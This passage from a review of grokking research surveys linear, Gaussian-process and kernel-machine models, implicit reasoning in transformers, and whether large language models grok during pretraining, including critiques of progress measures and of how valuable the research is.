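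To turn this into accuracy, Levi and colleagues count a prediction as right if its squared error is below a threshold ε. Accuracy then reaches about 95% when the loss falls to ε/4, which happens later for the test set. For very small ε, the delay in steps approaches

log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²), with r = d/n

With 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 41 steps for 10,000 examples and about 56,000 steps for 1,111 examples. If there are fewer examples than inputs, the student never learns some directions unless it has weight decay.

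Levi and colleagues call the jump an artefact of how they define accuracy, because nothing special happens to the student when its loss crosses the threshold. They say the same about the toy problem in *Omnigrok* where one network imitates another.

So a delayed jump doesn't require circuits, feature learning or weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with another solvable model, which groks without slingshots, regularisation or rounding errors. But the threshold explanation doesn't carry over to the original grokking run. Without weight decay, the linear student's test loss can only fall, while the OpenAI network's test loss rose for about 100,000 steps before it fell. Something other than the accuracy threshold must explain that rise, so the accounts based on circuits and features could still be right for modular arithmetic.

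### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts the label of a new example from the labels of similar training examples. Training adjusts a few settings of the similarity measure, such as the length scale, which controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found that Gaussian processes can grok on two classification tasks. In one, the label depended on three inputs and the other 37 were noise.

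They also got linear regression to grok, but only in a very contrived setting. The model had four features, x, x², x³ and sin(100x), of which only x was useful, and two training examples. The weights started at 0.0005 on x and 0.9 on each of the others. Test accuracy was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, and caught up at around epoch 2,000.

In both kinds of model, grokking disappeared when Miller and colleagues removed the penalty on complexity. They suggest that grokking may be possible in any model whose training balances error against complexity. This fits the idea that grokking is a slow move towards a simpler solution. But a complexity penalty can't be a general requirement, because the linear student groks without one.

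Miller and colleagues also write that no existing theory could explain grokking in a Gaussian process. This is true of theories that require a neural network's weights or circuits, but seems too strong for feature learning. Adjusting the length scale changes which examples the model treats as similar, and this is a simple version of the kernel change in Kumar and colleagues' account.

In a further experiment, Miller and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer on six arithmetic tasks mod 7, adding between 10 and 40 random bits to the inputs. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of these bits. The simple weight-decay formula for the delay has no term for useless inputs, so it could explain this only if the extra bits greatly changed how far the norm had to fall.

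### Kernel machines that find the waves

The non-neural result most relevant to modular addition comes from Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*. A kernel machine also predicts from similarities between examples, and normally its similarity rule is fixed. Mallinar and colleagues used an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine, which revises the rule in rounds:

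1. Fit the training data exactly with the current rule.
2. Find which changes to the input would change the output f most, by averaging over the training examples: G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ.
3. Set M = √G, use (xᵀMx′)² as the new similarity between x and x′, and start again.

Training loss was zero in every round. On arithmetic mod 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then climbed quickly to 100%. Test loss was flat over the same rounds, even when Mallinar and colleagues measured it only on the output for the correct answer. So a steadily falling loss crossing a threshold can't explain this jump, although it can explain the linear student's.

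During the flat rounds, the matrix M was already changing. In the part that links a to b, each row gradually became a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. A matrix like this is called circulant, and a Fourier transform splits it into separate waves. The same pattern appeared for multiplication once Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers by exponent.

They then used a random circulant matrix to transform the inputs to an ordinary kernel machine from the start. The machine learned addition without revising any features, and did better than the machines that had to learn the pattern. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table with the same kind of transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

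Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices carries out the Fourier multiplication algorithm. The proof assumes training on the whole table and uses a separate matrix for each possible answer, so it doesn't show how the machine generalises from part of the table.

These results rule out several explanations as general ones. The algorithm takes no gradient steps on weights, so grokking can't always depend on weight decay, slingshots or noise in the updates. It also leaves no training error, and in Tian's account that error drives feature learning. Mallinar and colleagues reject circuit efficiency as a general explanation too, since a kernel machine has no network weights whose norm could fall. This is right for efficiency as Varma and colleagues define it, but an exact kernel fit has the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel, of all functions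 that fit the data, so some preference for small solutions remains.

The lazy-to-rich account faces a similar objection, because the features improve from the first rounds, with no lazy phase beforehand. The results do support the broader claim that generalisation has to wait for suitable features. But this algorithm is designed to revise its features in every round, so it can't explain why gradient descent keeps changing a neural network's features when the training loss is already close to zero.

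The kernel machine results are also a reason to be cautious about sharp thresholds in the amount of data. Test accuracy rose fairly sharply at a training fraction of around 25%, but test loss improved gradually as the fraction grew. Bi and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they compute their order parameter from the network's internal activity rather than its accuracy.

### Two-step reasoning in transformers

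Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. In one task, composition, the network had to combine two facts without writing down the step in between. For example, given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should give the year Barack's wife was born. The main training set had 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step facts that follow from them.

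The network's behaviour clearly counts as grokking. It had fitted the training set by about step 14,000, but until then it never answered more than 9.2% of the unseen two-step questions correctly. Its accuracy on those questions approached 100% after around 50 times as many steps. At 512 examples per step, the network took about 23 passes through the data to memorise it and more than a thousand to generalise.

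However, the network did not learn to combine facts it had seen only on their own. For 5% of the single facts, the training set contained no two-step examples, and accuracy on questions that combined those facts was still zero after 2 million training steps. The network did better on a second task, comparison, in which it learned attributes such as people's ages and had to work out who was older. It grokked this task too, and it succeeded even on facts that had never been part of a training comparison.

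The circuits explain the difference. Wang and colleagues replaced the activity at one point in the network with activity from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. In composition, the lower layers look up the first fact and pass on its answer, "Michelle". The upper layers then look up the second fact. "Michelle" was already present in the middle of the network before grokking but had little influence on the final answer. That influence grew as the upper layers learned to look up the second fact.

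The network therefore needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers to use that fact in the second step. It doesn't learn to store that copy if the fact never appears in the second step during training. In comparison tasks, the network looks up both facts side by side in the lower layers, so one copy is enough. When Wang and colleagues made layers share weights, the network got better at composing the held-out facts, which supports this explanation.

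The paper explains the delay by circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a stand-in for the weight norm. In the main experiment, a memorising solution has to store about 312,000 facts, not counting the held-out ones, while the general solution needs at most two copies of 38,000. Raising the ratio of two-step to single facts increases how much a memorising solution must store relative to the general one, and it did make generalisation faster. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% test accuracy before it had finished fitting the training set, so there was no grokking. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay.

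Adding people and facts at a fixed ratio did not change the delay, measured in passes through the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the data matters, not its size, and that theories based on a critical dataset size need correcting. This conflicts less than it seems with the results of Varma and colleagues, who held the task fixed and added examples that the general solution already covered. Wang and colleagues instead made the task bigger, which adds facts that any solution must store. As Wang and colleagues point out, the efficiency argument then predicts that the ratio matters.

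A follow-up, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), reports results that are harder to explain as competition between two circuits. It studied transformers that share weights between layers and found that, at least on familiar kinds of question, a network that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as one that had. On this account, grokking connects memorised facts to an existing reasoning structure. Yang drew a similar conclusion from a small arithmetic transformer. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* also reports that a network can grok without using the general circuit and can acquire that circuit without grokking.

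### Do language models grok during pretraining?

In pretraining, the main stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A model that sees each text about once has little chance to memorise it first and find the rule later.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. Li and colleagues used ten versions of the model saved at different points in pretraining. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss had become low and stable, and measured generalisation by accuracy on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and scientific knowledge.

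The researchers report "local grokking", with late improvements on separate groups of data rather than a single late jump across all of it. They grouped training texts by when the model memorised them and benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, then matched the groups by similarity of content. In the four pairs they show for mathematics, benchmark accuracy rose after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

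Li and colleagues' result doesn't meet the usual definition of grokking. They acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it. A low loss on an unseen text is a kind of generalisation, so calling it memorisation reverses the usual meaning. The benchmarks also test different skills from next-token prediction, so they are not unseen examples of the training task. Grouping the benchmark questions also creates part of the pattern. If the researchers select questions that the model starts to answer consistently at a late step, accuracy on those questions will rise late.

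Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections. Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned each saved model before testing it, which may have contributed to the results. They also defined grokking from the training loss, without a validation set.

Muckatira and colleagues tried to build a closer equivalent. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They counted a pair as a training example if either version of its key phrase, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", appeared word for word in the training text, and as unseen otherwise.

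In the 60-million-weight models, accuracy usually reached 80% on the seen phrases first, then on the unseen phrases 100 to 900 steps later. This happened for five of the six grammatical patterns that passed the selection criteria, while the sixth showed no delay. Randomly dividing the pairs into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the delays. But phrases that appear in web text are also likely to contain more common words, and random groups don't control for that.

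Muckatira and colleagues describe the result as an analogue of grokking, which seems fair because 80% accuracy is short of perfect when guessing gives 50%, and the model had probably seen the same grammatical rule in many other sentences. The internal changes also differed from those in arithmetic networks. After the models generalised, the differences between their representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences spread over more directions, whereas effective rank typically falls in networks that grok arithmetic. These are measurements of different things, so the result doesn't refute the simplification account, but it doesn't support extending that account to language models.

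### Progress measures in larger models

In their review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. But they write that no study has yet shown that quantitative conclusions about grokking transfer directly to large-scale pretraining, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data.

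The evidence is better for the looser idea that internal changes can come before a new ability. According to the review, Angelica Chen and colleagues found that attention patterns reflecting grammar appeared in a language model before its scores on a grammar test improved, and that suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues found that circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, just before the model became much better at recall. In neither case did the model have to memorise its training set first.

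Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers identify a mechanism in the finished model, then look for it in earlier saved versions. Barez and colleagues say that researchers need to test such signals on outcomes not yet observed before relying on them as early warnings. The same objection applies to Nanda and colleagues' original progress measures.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that reveal hidden progress on sparse parity, modular addition and other group operations without task-specific analysis or knowledge of the final algorithm. These measures show less about what the network is computing, and the tasks are still small.

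Li and colleagues tested something similar on a large model, OLMoE. They recorded the route each training text took through the model's experts, and found that the routes for different texts became more alike after the loss had levelled off. Both this similarity and a measure of how smoothly a route passes from layer to layer correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 or more in every domain. But the correlations come from at most ten saved versions of one model, all saved after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Many quantities that change steadily during training would correlate strongly with accuracy over so few points. The result shows that the measures can track an improvement already under way, but doesn't show that they can predict one.

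### Does it matter if large models don't grok?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking seldom arises in practice. It occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and usually weakens as the dataset grows. Researchers have had to enlarge the starting weights to produce it on other data, as Liu, Michaud and Tegmark did with images. Barez and colleagues agree that grokking appears almost exclusively in closed domains, but add that general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour.

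If nobody training a real model has to deal with grokking, explaining it has little practical value in itself. Jeffares and van der Schaar therefore want researchers to judge explanations by what they add to our understanding of deep learning more broadly. As an example of an explanation that fails this standard, they invented a "theory" based on how many of a network's weights are prime numbers after rounding. The theory is useless, even though the count tracks test performance during grokking and also tracks double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks get bigger.

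The parody is most damaging to measures that merely follow the test curve. Other work on grokking is less vulnerable because researchers changed the weight decay, the starting features or the training data and checked whether the network responded as predicted. By contrast, nobody has shown that giving a network more prime-valued weights makes it generalise sooner. Still, a successful prediction about grokking meets Jeffares and van der Schaar's standard only if it leads to something useful elsewhere. Varma and colleagues' prediction of ungrokking is impressive, but so far it is mainly a finding about small networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar do credit grokking research with some wider benefits, including better progress measures and the more numerically stable softmax from Prieto and colleagues.

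One objection is that nobody can know in advance which explanation will be useful. The reply is that a noisy guess is still better than a random one, and that researchers and funders already make such guesses.

The usual defence of grokking research is that grokking is a good test case, and Jeffares and van der Schaar largely accept this. The experiments are cheap and require little specialist knowledge, and the networks are simple enough for mathematical proofs. The kernel-machine experiments, for example, needed only a 61-by-61 table and 30 rounds of an algorithm. A similar test on a large language model would be far more expensive and harder to interpret.

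*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more practical reason to study grokking. Developers are running out of new high-quality text, and grokking suggests that a model might gain a new ability from much longer training on the text they already have. This is still speculative, because the transformers that learned two-step reasoning needed more than a thousand passes through clean, invented facts, and neither pretraining study tested that many passes through real text.
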